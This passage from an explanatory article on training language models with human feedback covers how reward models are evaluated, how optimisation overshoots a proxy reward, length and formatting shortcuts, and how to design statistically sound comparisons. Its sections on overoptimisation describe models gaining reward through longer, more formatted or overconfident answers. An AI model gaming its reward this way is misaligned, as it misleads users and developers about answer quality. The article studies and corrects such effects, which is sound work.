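| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | -34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

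A developer who mixes LMArena votes with Anthropic's data is therefore combining the preferences of people who dislike refusals with those of people who dislike compliance with dangerous requests. Anthropic's data also shows a dislike of uncertainty, so a model trained on it could learn to sound more certain than is justified.

These effects are correlations, and Movva and colleagues warn that the features may not have caused people's choices. Hostility to environmentalism, for example, is unlikely to explain the result for sustainability, because most of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. When the researchers read the examples, they found that the answers had brought up sustainability when nobody had asked about it. People were probably rejecting irrelevance, but a reward model could learn to penalise the topic even when a user wants to know about it.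 To test whether a feature affects people's choices, a developer could add or remove it while keeping the rest of the answer the same, and have annotators compare the two versions.

When predicting people's choices, the features achieve about two-thirds of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. They also matched at least one of the reasons annotators wrote in 60% of cases, compared with 33% for features picked at random. But the method is unlikely to find the problem that Hosking and colleagues found. The numerical representations contain little information about whether an answer is true, and Movva and colleagues left out questions with objectively correct answers, such as those in mathematics and programming.

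The method can also show which features divide people. In the Community Alignment data, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's win rate by 48 points, but an estimated 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Adjusting the format for each user is fairly harmless, but adjusting political opinions is riskier because users could end up hearing only what they already believe.

Developers can also use the features to change the labels. Movva and colleagues reversed the recorded choices in the 1,000 LMArena comparisons that most clearly set a refusal against an unsafe answer. A reward model trained on the original votes picked the safe answer on 8.9% of a benchmark's safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. A model trained after the reversal picked it on 46.2%, and results on other subjects hardly changed.

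Reversing LMArena users' votes replaces their preferences with the developer's policy. It doesn't correct mistakes as fact-checking does, because the users probably did prefer the answers they voted for. Reversing votes may well be right for requests that could hurt someone, but the developer should keep the original votes and record which ones it changed. Otherwise, people who later use the data will mistake the developer's policy for users' preferences.

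## Checking what the reward model learned

A reward model trained on careful labels can still be poor. If annotators mostly chose accurate answers that were also long, the model may learn to reward accuracy, length or some mixture of the two. Developers usually test how often it scores the annotators' preferred answer higher on comparisons held out of training, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

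A reward model can't reach 100% accuracy when annotators disagree, and its maximum accuracy depends on how the disagreement is spread across pairs. InstructGPT's annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. If every pair had split them about 84 to 16, a reward model that always favoured the majority's choice would match 84% of individual labels. If they had instead been unanimous on 45% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would be about the same, but no reward model could match more than about 73% of the labels. A score of 73% might therefore be mediocre or the best possible, and the developer needs several labels per test pair to find out which.

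*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested reward models and AI judges against 16,038 public votes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena. The best reward model matched 67% of the votes, and the best combination of AI judges matched 69%. Each comparison had only one vote, so these results can't show how much room for improvement was left.

### Equal accuracy, different answers

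Accuracy counts every mistake equally, but best-of-n depends only on which answer the reward model ranks first. The correct order of the four answers to the egg question was A, D, C, B. Suppose one reward model swaps the last two and another swaps the first two. Each gets five of the six pairs right, an accuracy of 83%. With best-of-4, the first model selects A, the best answer, and the second selects D, which leaves out the cold water.

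The difference can be much larger with more answers. Ten answers form 45 pairs. A reward model that puts the worst answer first and ranks the other nine correctly gets nine pairs wrong, so its accuracy is 80%. Another reward model could put the best answer first and get nine pairs wrong among the rest. Both have the same accuracy, but best-of-10 gives the user the worst answer with the first model and the best answer with the second.

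Accuracy also ignores the size of the score gaps, which is why it barely fell when Wu swapped a tenth of the labels.

### How well benchmarks predict the trained model

The surest test is to train a language model with each reward model and compare the results, but this is expensive. Benchmarks are a cheaper substitute. *RewardBench* (2024), which Nvidia used to test its reward models, covers chat, reasoning and safety. Leading reward models soon scored above 90%. Liu and colleagues at Skywork compared 31 open reward models and found that moving from about 80 to over 90 on RewardBench didn't reliably bring better results on newer benchmarks. Sixteen of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data.

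Frick and colleagues checked reward models' benchmark scores against people's opinions of the language models trained with them. They used each of nine reward models to train a separate copy of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Each reward model scored 16 of Llama's answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired its top answer with a lower-ranked one for DPO. Visitors to LMArena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' answers. Five of the trained models scored above the original Llama, and four scored slightly below it. The best would beat the original in about 55% of comparisons.

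Accuracy on individual human votes was the best predictor of these results, with a correlation of 0.77. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with them. A reward model's ability to rank 20 well-known language models correctly overall predicted almost nothing. Its accuracy on the kinds of prompt it handled less well was more informative than its average accuracy, perhaps because training exploits any weak area. But with only nine reward models, the true value of the 0.77 correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers picked this measure as the best of many they tried.

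*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Most of its 1,865 prompts are unpublished requests from real users. In most categories, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Another category tests the gaps between scores. If a prompt asks for a colour of the rainbow, "red" and "green" are equally good answers, so the gap between their scores should be smaller than the gap between either score and that of a wrong answer.

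The researchers used each of 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers (best-of-16) on seven sets of tasks, including mathematics, programming and factual questions. The models' average results on these tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with their benchmark scores. This is good evidence that the benchmark helps in choosing a reward model for best-of-n. It is weaker evidence about whether users will like the answers, since most of the tasks test correctness.

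Results were different for reinforcement learning. The team trained a Tülu model with 17 of the reward models. Very poor reward models gave poor results, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on the benchmark produced about equally good language models, provided that they suited the model in training. Two kinds of mismatch lowered performance sharply:

- The reward model started from Meta's Llama Instruct model instead of a Tülu model. Both descend from the same pretrained Llama, so even a difference in later training was enough.
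- The reward model had learned from one collection of prompts, and reinforcement learning used another.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models failed to improve the language model. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a successful reward model's training recipe to their own model and prompts instead of downloading the finished reward model. This supports collecting new comparisons of answers from the model being trained, although the experiment didn't vary where the answers came from.

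Newer benchmarks still don't predict well how reward models will perform in use. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with their ranking in reinforcement learning. Both correlations are weak, though higher than those of the two older benchmarks it was compared with.

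*R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out their reasons before giving a verdict. On Nvidia's HelpSteer3 data, their accuracies ranged only from 73% to 76% and correlated at 0.37 with the quality of the language models they were used to train. A score based on both the verdicts and the reasons correlated at 0.95. Part of this difference comes from the narrow range of accuracies, which makes any correlation with accuracy hard to detect. The comparison also included reward models trained to give sound reasons. Checking the reasons is still a sensible precaution, because a reward model can reach the right verdict through a shortcut that fails on other prompts.

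### How optimisation outruns the reward model

A benchmark uses a fixed set of answers, while training keeps producing new ones and favours those with high scores. This can lead to overoptimisation, as when best-of-16 kept selecting the hard yolk. Measuring the effect would take an enormous number of human judgements, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) simulated them.

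In "Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization", researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project and treated its scores as the truth. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of them. They then optimised language models against a proxy, using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the answers with the gold model. The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell.

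For best-of-n, three formulas describe the gold score:

KL = ln n - (n - 1)/n

d = √KL

R = d(α - βd)

Here n is the number of answers sampled per prompt. KL (Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the selected answers as a group differ from the model's ordinary answers. R is the average gain in gold score over a single unselected answer. The constant α sets how quickly the gold score rises at first, and β sets how quickly optimisation reduces the gain. Both constants depend on the proxy's size and training data. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β).

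Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25:

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance (d) | Gain in gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Nearly all the benefit comes by n = 16, and sampling 60,000 answers is hardly better than sampling four. These constants are invented, but Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000 and found that it accurately predicted results up to n = 60,000. They found a similar curve for reinforcement learning, R = d(α - β ln d), with different constants. Reinforcement learning needs a much larger KL to reach its peak, so knowing a safe KL for one method doesn't help much in choosing one for the other.

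Random error alone can't explain the fall in quality. If half the variation in the proxy's scores is real quality and half is noise, an answer that scores 2 points above average is, on average, 1 point better. Selecting high-scoring answers therefore still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. For quality to fall, the proxy has to be wrong about unusual answers in a consistent direction. For example, it may have learned from moderately long answers that longer ones are better, and then give its highest scores to answers far too long to be useful.

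Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't. Malik and colleagues later found that a second pass sometimes helps. In the reinforcement learning runs, a KL penalty worked no better than stopping early.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation leaves out an important source of error: people can choose answers that only look right, whereas the gold model's labels are correct by definition. If annotators overlook confident errors, a language model could raise its gold score by becoming more confidently wrong, and the experiment would count this as an improvement. The gold and proxy models are also both GPT-3 reward models, so they may share mistakes that comparing them can't reveal. The language models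 also weren't capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately.

Some evidence doesn't depend on a gold model. Frick and colleagues used reward models to choose among up to 32 computer programs, then ran the programs to see whether they worked. With many of the reward models, the success rate eventually fell as the number of programs to choose from grew. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) extended the research to DPO and similar methods, and found that quality also rises and then falls there, even though these methods have no separate reward model to exploit. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that combining several reward models reduces overoptimization. If one model overrates an answer because of an error, the others may not, but combining models doesn't help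 with errors they share.

Gao and colleagues couldn't find a clean rule for the effect of more comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which answers' true qualities follow a bell curve:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

M is the number of comparisons, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, σ is the spread in the quality of answers, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The gain is limited by K or the logarithm, whichever is smaller, so collecting more data or optimising harder helps only if it raises the smaller of the two.

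To test this, they used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score closely followed √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. A curve based on ln M fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, but the square root fitted the larger proxies better. The pattern also held when random noise changed a third of the labels. Returns diminish quickly on this curve: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only 40%, and doubling the 300,000 adds less than 3%. Because the comparisons came from a gold model, a developer can't assume that human labels follow the same curve. The result also applies only to adding more labels of the same kind, and different labels that correct a specific fault could help much more.

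### How much of the gain was length

Length is the best-studied shortcut. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three sets of comparisons and measured how much of the rise in reward came from longer answers. They grouped answers by length in 20-token ranges and compared the rewards within each group before and after reinforcement learning, because a rise within a group couldn't come from length.

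| Dataset | Average length before and after, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length |
|---|---|---|
| WebGPT: general questions, human labels | 100 → 230 | 2% |
| Stack: technical questions, labels from upvotes | 203 → 257 | 53% |
| RLCD: conversations, machine-made labels | 59 → 94 | 27% |

The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded an answer only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, AI judges preferred the resulting model's answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary reinforcement learning. On the other two datasets, the length formula did slightly better than the reward model. Someone relying on AI-judged win rates without adjusting for length could therefore have credited the human labels with an improvement that rewarding length alone could produce.

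But length was only part of the explanation. On WebGPT, the researchers also sampled eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest. These were longer than the answers from the model trained on the length formula, yet they won only 48% of comparisons. Training for length seems to have also made answers more descriptive, perhaps because a penalty for straying from the starting model discouraged repetition.

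The WebGPT comparisons were only mildly biased toward longer answers. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched 56% of the labels, and the reward model matched 61.5%. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The bias was larger in the scores than in the labels because length was easier to learn than quality. Singhal and colleagues found that the model learned little from most pairs and was confident mainly where it could choose by length, including many pairs where that choice was wrong.

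No remedy worked on every dataset. Removing comparisons until neither longer nor shorter answers won more often cut the WebGPT reward model's accuracy to 52.6%, hardly better than guessing. On RLCD, it left most of the correlation with length in place. On Stack, it produced a language model whose answers averaged 148 tokens, compared with 257 for the ordinary model, and beat the ordinary model's answers in 57% of comparisons. Balancing by length is easy enough to try, but the developer has to check what else it removed.

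### Finding and removing other shortcuts

Developers can look for some shortcuts by counting features of the text. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and the symbols that produce bold text, and measures the share of words an answer repeats from the question. It then corrects for these features when scoring, without retraining the reward model.

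Counting only finds features that someone thought to count. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from 50 pairs of answers that a reward model has scored and generates possible explanations for the scores. After testing these on rewritten answers, the researchers kept six likely shortcuts. To remove a shortcut, they had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected answer in each pair while changing as little else as possible, then trained the reward model further on the new pairs. The changed answer is still labeled as rejected, so the feature no longer helps the model predict which answer is preferred.

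*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) edits the reward model directly. A reward model's last layer computes the score as a weighted sum of many internal numbers. The researchers used lengthened and shortened versions of answers to find which combination of these numbers tracks length, and did the same for features such as formatting, confidence, flattery and emojis. They then reduced the weight on each combination as far as they could without losing too much accuracy on ordinary comparisons. For a new set of answers, the method applies the edits for the features that most affect the scores.

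The average accuracy of five reward models rose from 32.8% to 50.8% on LMArena votes chosen because style conflicted with people's preference. This is a large gain, but it only brings the models from well below chance to about chance. On two other tests of bias, accuracy rose by 8.3 and 6.9 percentage points.

The edit also affected the language models trained with one of these reward models. A small Qwen model's answers averaged 274 words before reinforcement learning, which lengthened them to 331 words with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one. An AI judge rated the quality of the answers at 4.24 out of 10 before training, 4.29 after training with the original reward model, and 4.53 after training with the edited one. With a small Llama model, the edit made answers shorter and less flattering but left quality unchanged.

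### Changing one feature at a time

A developer can run a simple version of these tests without special software. Take an answer, change one feature, keep the facts the same and score both versions. Suppose answer A, which correctly recommends six minutes for the egg, gets these invented scores:

| Version of answer A | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | n/a |
| Reworded, with the same length and style | 2.1 | +0.1 |
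| Same facts, with headings and bullet points | 2.9 | +0.9 |
| Same facts, padded to three times the length | 2.6 | +0.6 |
| "Six minutes" changed to "ten minutes" | 1.7 | -0.3 |

The rewording shows how much the score moves when nothing important changes. A reward score has no natural unit, so the factual error provides a scale by showing how much the score moves when something that matters to the user changes. In this example, adding headings and bullet points raises the score three times as much as getting the cooking time wrong lowers it. If the effects add up, a neatly formatted answer with a cooking time that gives a hard yolk would score 2.6, higher than the plain correct answer.

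*DynaCF* (2026) provides two measures for repeating the test on many comparisons. It changes only the surface of the chosen answer and leaves the rejected one alone. If m is the chosen answer's lead before the change and m′ its lead afterwards, then:

margin change = |m - m′|

preference flip = 1 if m′ < 0, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the reward model scored the formatted version of A at 2.9 and a rejected answer at 2.4. Removing the formatting turns A's lead of 0.5 into a deficit of 0.4, a margin change of 0.9. The preference flips, so the reward model had matched the annotator's choice only because of the formatting.

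A change in score may be justified, because people may find bullet points easier to read. Annotators can check this by comparing the same two versions. A gap of 0.9 between the reward model's scores implies that 71% of annotators should choose the formatted version. If only 55% do, the gap should be about 0.2, and the reward model overestimates a mild preference.

The test needs perhaps a hundred prompts of different kinds, because a single answer is weak evidence, and a person should check a sample of the rewrites for accidental changes in meaning. The test should add the feature to some answers and remove it from others, because rewriting can introduce other changes. The developer can also compare best-of-16 selections with randomly chosen answers to the same prompts. If the selected answers are much longer or contain far more bullet points, reinforcement learning will probably change the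 language model's answers in the same way.

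## Designing a test of whether the feedback worked

A reward model that passes these checks may still fail to improve the language model trained with it. If the language model does improve, something other than the feedback may be the cause. The model has also had more training, it probably writes longer answers, and its training run may have gone well by chance. To find out whether a feedback design worked, a developer has to compare the model with another that differs only in the feedback.

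Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to make fewer factual errors about medicines, and can spend the annotation budget either on ordinary comparisons or on marking faulty passages. A fair test would go like this:

1. Before training, write down the intended change, how to measure it and how large it must be to matter. For example, the share of answers in which pharmacists find a factual error should be at least five percentage points lower with marking than with comparisons.
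2. Start both designs from the same model, with the same prompts and the same number of paid hours.
3. Train each design several times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.
4. Have people who supplied none of the training data judge answers to new prompts, without knowing which model wrote them.
5. Use at least two forms of evaluation, such as error counts and overall comparisons. Bansal and colleagues found that an evaluation tends to favour the model trained on the same form of feedback.
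6. Measure some things that should stay the same, such as programming ability and how often the model refuses harmless questions. A chatbot that refuses to discuss medicines makes no errors about them.

The first step prevents a team from choosing its measure after seeing the results. If a team tests ten unrelated measures and the designs are equally good, there is a 40% chance that at least one measure shows a significant difference at the usual 5% level. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for comparing models, which offers Holm's correction for this problem. With ten measures, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on until one misses its threshold. The library applies the correction to every comparison, including those a researcher might prefer to leave out.

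Looking for unexpected changes is still worthwhile if the team confirms them on new data. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) first tested seven aspects of models' behaviour after training on harmful advice. The overall score didn't change, but two aspects shifted clearly. Kaplan then wrote new questions about those two and reported only the results from the new questions.

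### Equal budgets

Equal numbers of labels can take very different amounts of time to collect. In Scheurer and colleagues' experiment, for example, the demonstrations took more than three times as long as the same number of comparisons.

In *Balancing the Budget*, Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter (2025) used more than 1,000 training runs to find the best split between demonstrations and comparisons. They covered summarising, general helpfulness, precise instructions and school mathematics, with budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples. Below about 1,000 examples, using only demonstrations worked best. With larger budgets, a higher share of comparisons did better. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with 25% demonstrations worked as well as 20,000 with 75% demonstrations.

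Training on comparisons alone produced poor results, especially in mathematics, where the untrained model often gave an answer without showing its working. Devoting less than a tenth of the budget to demonstrations taught the model to show its steps and improved results by 15% to 20%.

The main results assume that a demonstration and a comparison cost the same. Demonstrations usually cost more, so the results probably understate the advantage of comparisons at large budgets and may overstate the advantage of demonstrations at small ones. The two kinds of data also came from different collections. For summarization, the demonstrations were summaries written by the Reddit posters themselves, which people had liked less than summaries by paid annotators, so better demonstrations might have changed the result.

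When comparisons are collected in rounds, each feedback design needs new comparisons of its own model's answers after the first round, because the two designs will have produced different models. If both designs used answers from only one of the models, the design that produced that model would have an advantage unrelated to the form of feedback.

### Judges who did not supply the training data

The people who supplied the feedback may like the trained model because it has picked up their particular tastes. In an early attempt to check InstructGPT for this, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group of annotators from the same suppliers, without the screening test that the first group had passed. The new annotators also clearly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and agreed with each other slightly more often than the original group did (77.3% against 72.6%).

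The team also divided the original annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The reward models predicted 69.6% of the choices made by the held-out group, compared with 72.4% for the groups in the training data. Most of what they learned therefore applied across annotators, though a little was specific to the people they were trained on. The researchers split the prompts by customer, so that no customer's prompts appeared in both the training data and the test.

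Testing with new annotators from the same suppliers was good practice in 2022, but Ouyang and colleagues called the test preliminary. Annotators from the same suppliers may resemble one another more than they resemble the chatbot's users. New annotators can also miss the same confidently stated errors as the people who trained the model, so the medicines test needs pharmacists.

### How many judgements are enough

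Suppose judges compare the two models' answers to 500 prompts and prefer the first design's answer 55% of the time. If p is the win rate and n is the number of independent judgements, the 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 - p)/n)

This gives 55% plus or minus 4.4 points, or about 50.6% to 59.4%. The interval excludes 50%, so the first design appears slightly better.

But if 50 annotators made ten judgements each, the judgements aren't independent. An annotator who likes short answers will keep choosing the model that writes them. Let m be the number of judgements per person and ρ the correlation between two judgements by the same person. The variance of the win rate then grows by a factor of

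1 + (m - 1)ρ

With ten judgements per annotator and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.9. The 500 judgements are therefore equivalent to only about 260 independent ones, and the interval widens to about 49% to 61%, which includes 50%. With 250 annotators making two judgements each, the factor would be 1.1, but the developer would have to instruct five times as many people.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty et al., 2026) measured this effect in simulations based on real safety labels. The simulations compared two artificial models, one that labelled content as people did and one with some of its labels scrambled, to see how much human data was needed to tell them apart. One dataset contained social media comments that people had rated for toxicity in batches of 20. For this dataset, 500 ratings seemed enough to detect a difference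 in accuracy when the simulation ignored which person had given each rating, but 2,500 were needed when it kept the batches together.

Judgements of the same pair of answers are also related. *DramaGrow* (2026), a study of AI-written drama series, had five annotators judge each of 96 pairs. It treats the 480 judgements as related observations of 96 pairs rather than 480 independent ones. Extra judges make the verdict on each pair more reliable, but they don't show how the models perform on other prompts.

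Before paying for human judgements, a developer can estimate how many the test needs. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives the formula n ≈ 2.63/δ², where n is the number of judgements and δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50%. With n judgements, the test has a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. The last column multiplies Lee's figure by 1.9 to allow for annotators who make ten judgements each.

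| True win rate | Independent judgements needed | Needed with ten per annotator |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 260 | 500 |
| 55% | 1,050 | 2,000 |
| 52% | 6,600 | 12,500 |

When the true win rate is 55%, a test with 500 independent judgements has only about a 61% chance of producing a significant result. With ten judgements per annotator, the chance falls to 37%. Lee therefore warns against concluding from an inconclusive test that two models are equally good.

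The same warning applies to measures that the feedback should not change. If the developer will accept at most a two-point rise in refusals, the whole interval for the change has to lie below two points. An estimated rise of half a point isn't enough if its interval runs from -3 to 4.

Comparing the two designs' answers directly takes fewer judgements than comparing each with a third model. Suppose the first design beats an older model 55% of the time and the second beats it 52% of the time, with 500 independent judgements for each. The difference is three points, with a margin of error of about six because both win rates are uncertain.

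Developers also need a rule for counting ties. *Command A* (2025), the AI company Cohere's report on its model, counts a tie as half a win. With 40 wins, 30 ties and 30 losses, this gives a win rate of 55%, while dropping the ties gives 57%. Either method is acceptable if the developer chooses it in advance. Cohere's evaluations used 800 comparisons by about 65 annotators, or roughly 12 each. If judgements by the same annotator had a correlation of 0.1, those 800 would provide about as much information as 375 independent ones.

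AI judges can supply thousands of judgements cheaply, but the usual formula for standard errors understates the uncertainty in the results. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that accounted for the choice of judge and the wording of its instructions. In two applications, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller, so the true margins of error were two to three times as wide. Adding more prompts doesn't remove this uncertainty, because the same judge has the same bias on all of them. The developer also has to vary the judge and its instructions.

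### Separating the design from the training run

Even 10,000 judgements of two models can only show which model is better. If the developer trained only one model with each feedback design, the better model may be better because of a favourable random seed.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used three seeds to repeat part of an experiment on political opinions. They measured how often a model sided with one group of survey respondents over another. The typical standard deviation across seeds ranged from 1 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and the training methods. At the upper end, two runs of the same design would differ by about nine points on average. A developer who trained each design once could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the feedback.

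Kaplan recommends two further checks, borrowed from how laboratories test measuring instruments. The first compares two sets of answers from the same model, which should differ only by chance. The second introduces changes of known size to see whether the test detects them. Kaplan did this by training models on medical advice and varying the share that was subtly harmful. For human feedback, a developer could train extra models with 10% and 20% of the labels reversed. If the test can't distinguish these models from the one trained on the original labels, it probably can't detect a modest improvement in label quality.

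Kaplan's experiment also showed that a test can miss a change because of how the model is set up. When one model reasoned step by step before answering, as it normally does, its answers barely changed until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, its answers became steadily worse as the harmful share rose. Developers should therefore test a model with reasoning on and off if users may encounter both settings.

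### Adjusting for length

Longer answers often win comparisons, so a design that makes answers longer may look better than it is. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimated what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the model it was compared with. They fitted this formula to the AI judge's verdicts:

P(model preferred) = 1/(1 + exp(-(M + L + D)))

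M is the model's overall quality, L is the effect of the difference in length, and D is how hard the prompt is for each model. L levels off for large differences, since going from 2,000 words to 3,000 matters less than going from 100 to 1,100. After fitting the formula, the researchers set L to zero and averaged the resulting probabilities over all prompts. If M and D add up to 0.2 and L is 0.6, the model wins 69% of the time before the adjustment and 55% after.

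To test the method, they told models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. One version of GPT-4 won between 22.9% and 64.3% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers, depending only on this instruction. The adjustment narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and a ranking based on public votes from 0.94 to 0.98, although this increase could be due to chance.

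The length-adjusted win rate should appear beside the ordinary win rate, not replace it. If the feedback was meant to make answers more complete, some of the extra length is useful, and the adjustment removes part of the intended improvement from the score. The adjustment also can't show what the model would write if it had to be brief. A developer can find that out by asking both models for answers of about 150 words and having people compare them.

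### Public voting and its critics

LMArena, now called Arena, is an attractive test because the judges are members of the public who use their own prompts and don't know which models they are comparing. The site uses a version of the Bradley-Terry model to turn their votes into scores. A lead of 100 points means a model should win about 64% of the comparisons that don't end in a tie.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these comparisons and found that some companies tested many unreleased models and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on Arena, as the paper acknowledges.

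Publishing the best of many scores exaggerates a model's quality even if all the versions are identical. If a company enters the same model ten times and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues tested this on a small scale by entering one model twice under different names. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different versions scored 1,059 and 1,097.

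They also simulated larger numbers of entries. The paper puts the gain at about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another, which is hard to reconcile. Arena replied that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the two scores for the identical model have overlapping margins of error, and said that any company may test several versions if there is capacity.

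The overlap shows that the 17-point difference could be due to chance, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only its higher score benefits from chance. Arena's argument about new votes is stronger, since votes cast after the choice can't have influenced it. The site said that if more than ten versions had been tested in parallel, it would label the released model's score provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes. Similarly, if a team testing feedback designs trains five versions and picks the one with the highest win rate, it should measure that version again on new prompts.

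New votes don't help if a company has trained its model to suit Arena's voters. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena replied that ArenaHard consists of 500 fixed prompts scored by an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how the public would vote. That is correct, but the result still shows that training on prompts like those in a test can raise a model's score without making the model better in general.

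An Arena ranking also can't show which feedback design worked, because the competing models differ in almost everything. Frick and colleagues avoided this by training nine models from the same Llama model and changing only the reward model. Public voting is much more informative when the developer controls how the entries differ.

### Finding which stage caused a change

Most models go through supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations before they learn from comparisons, so researchers who test only the finished model may credit the comparisons with an effect of the demonstrations. For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) saved copies of Llama and Qwen models throughout training and asked each copy 550 questions on 11 contested subjects. They used GPT-4o to classify the answers as supporting, neutral or opposed.

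Supervised fine-tuning had large effects that appeared early. On immigration, training one Llama model on real conversations with ChatGPT raised the share of neutral answers by 38 percentage points, with most of the increase in the first tenth of training. Training it on Alpaca's synthetic instructions instead left neutrality almost unchanged and raised support by 15 points. Bhatia and colleagues suggest that the model trained on ChatGPT conversations copied ChatGPT's tendency to stay neutral. A developer who tested only the finished model might have attributed this neutrality to the annotators' comparisons.

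The researchers conclude that later training on a standard set of comparisons changed the models' values very little, but their results varied by training method. On climate change, support rose by only one point with DPO, but by 20 with PPO and 27 with a third method. They attribute the smaller changes to the comparisons, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar values and so provided little signal for changing the model's values. When they trained on pairs built to differ in values, the model's views could shift. Before testing whether comparisons can change a behaviour, a developer should check that the two answers in each pair differ in that behaviour.

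Liu and colleagues used pairs of this kind in their October 2026 study. They took survey questions that two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually answered differently, and made 11 training sets in which one group's share of the answers ranged from 0% to 100%. They then trained three base models in five ways. All five began with supervised fine-tuning, and four continued with DPO, with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or with both in either order.

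When most training examples gave one group's answer, the models gave that group's answer even more often than the examples did on questions covered in training. Training routes that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance least, and DPO followed by GRPO had a weaker effect than GRPO followed by DPO. A team that changes both its feedback and its training method therefore can't tell which one caused a change in the model's opinions.

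However, the measurement has a serious problem. The models answered by giving an option number, and when the researchers reversed the order of the options, the measured effect mostly reversed too. The models had apparently learned to prefer certain numbers as well as certain opinions. Asking them to answer in ordinary sentences would better test whether the opinions themselves had changed. The models also learned from survey answers rather than people's judgements of a chatbot's replies, so the effects may differ in size with ordinary feedback.

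The study by Liu and colleagues shows why a test needs a suitable comparison model and measures that the feedback should not change. It included eight tests of general ability, covering areas such as mathematics and common sense. The mix of opinions made no consistent difference to the scores, but most trained models did worse than the original on two of the tests. The training itself caused this decline, though someone who compared only one trained model with the original might have blamed the opinions.

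In another experiment, small models were trained only on a larger model's answers to questions about mathematics, general knowledge and common sense, yet they took on some of the larger model's political preferences. This complicates comparisons between human and AI feedback, because if a language model supplies the data for only one design, a difference in the results may come from that model's opinions rather than the form of feedback.

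### How users test models

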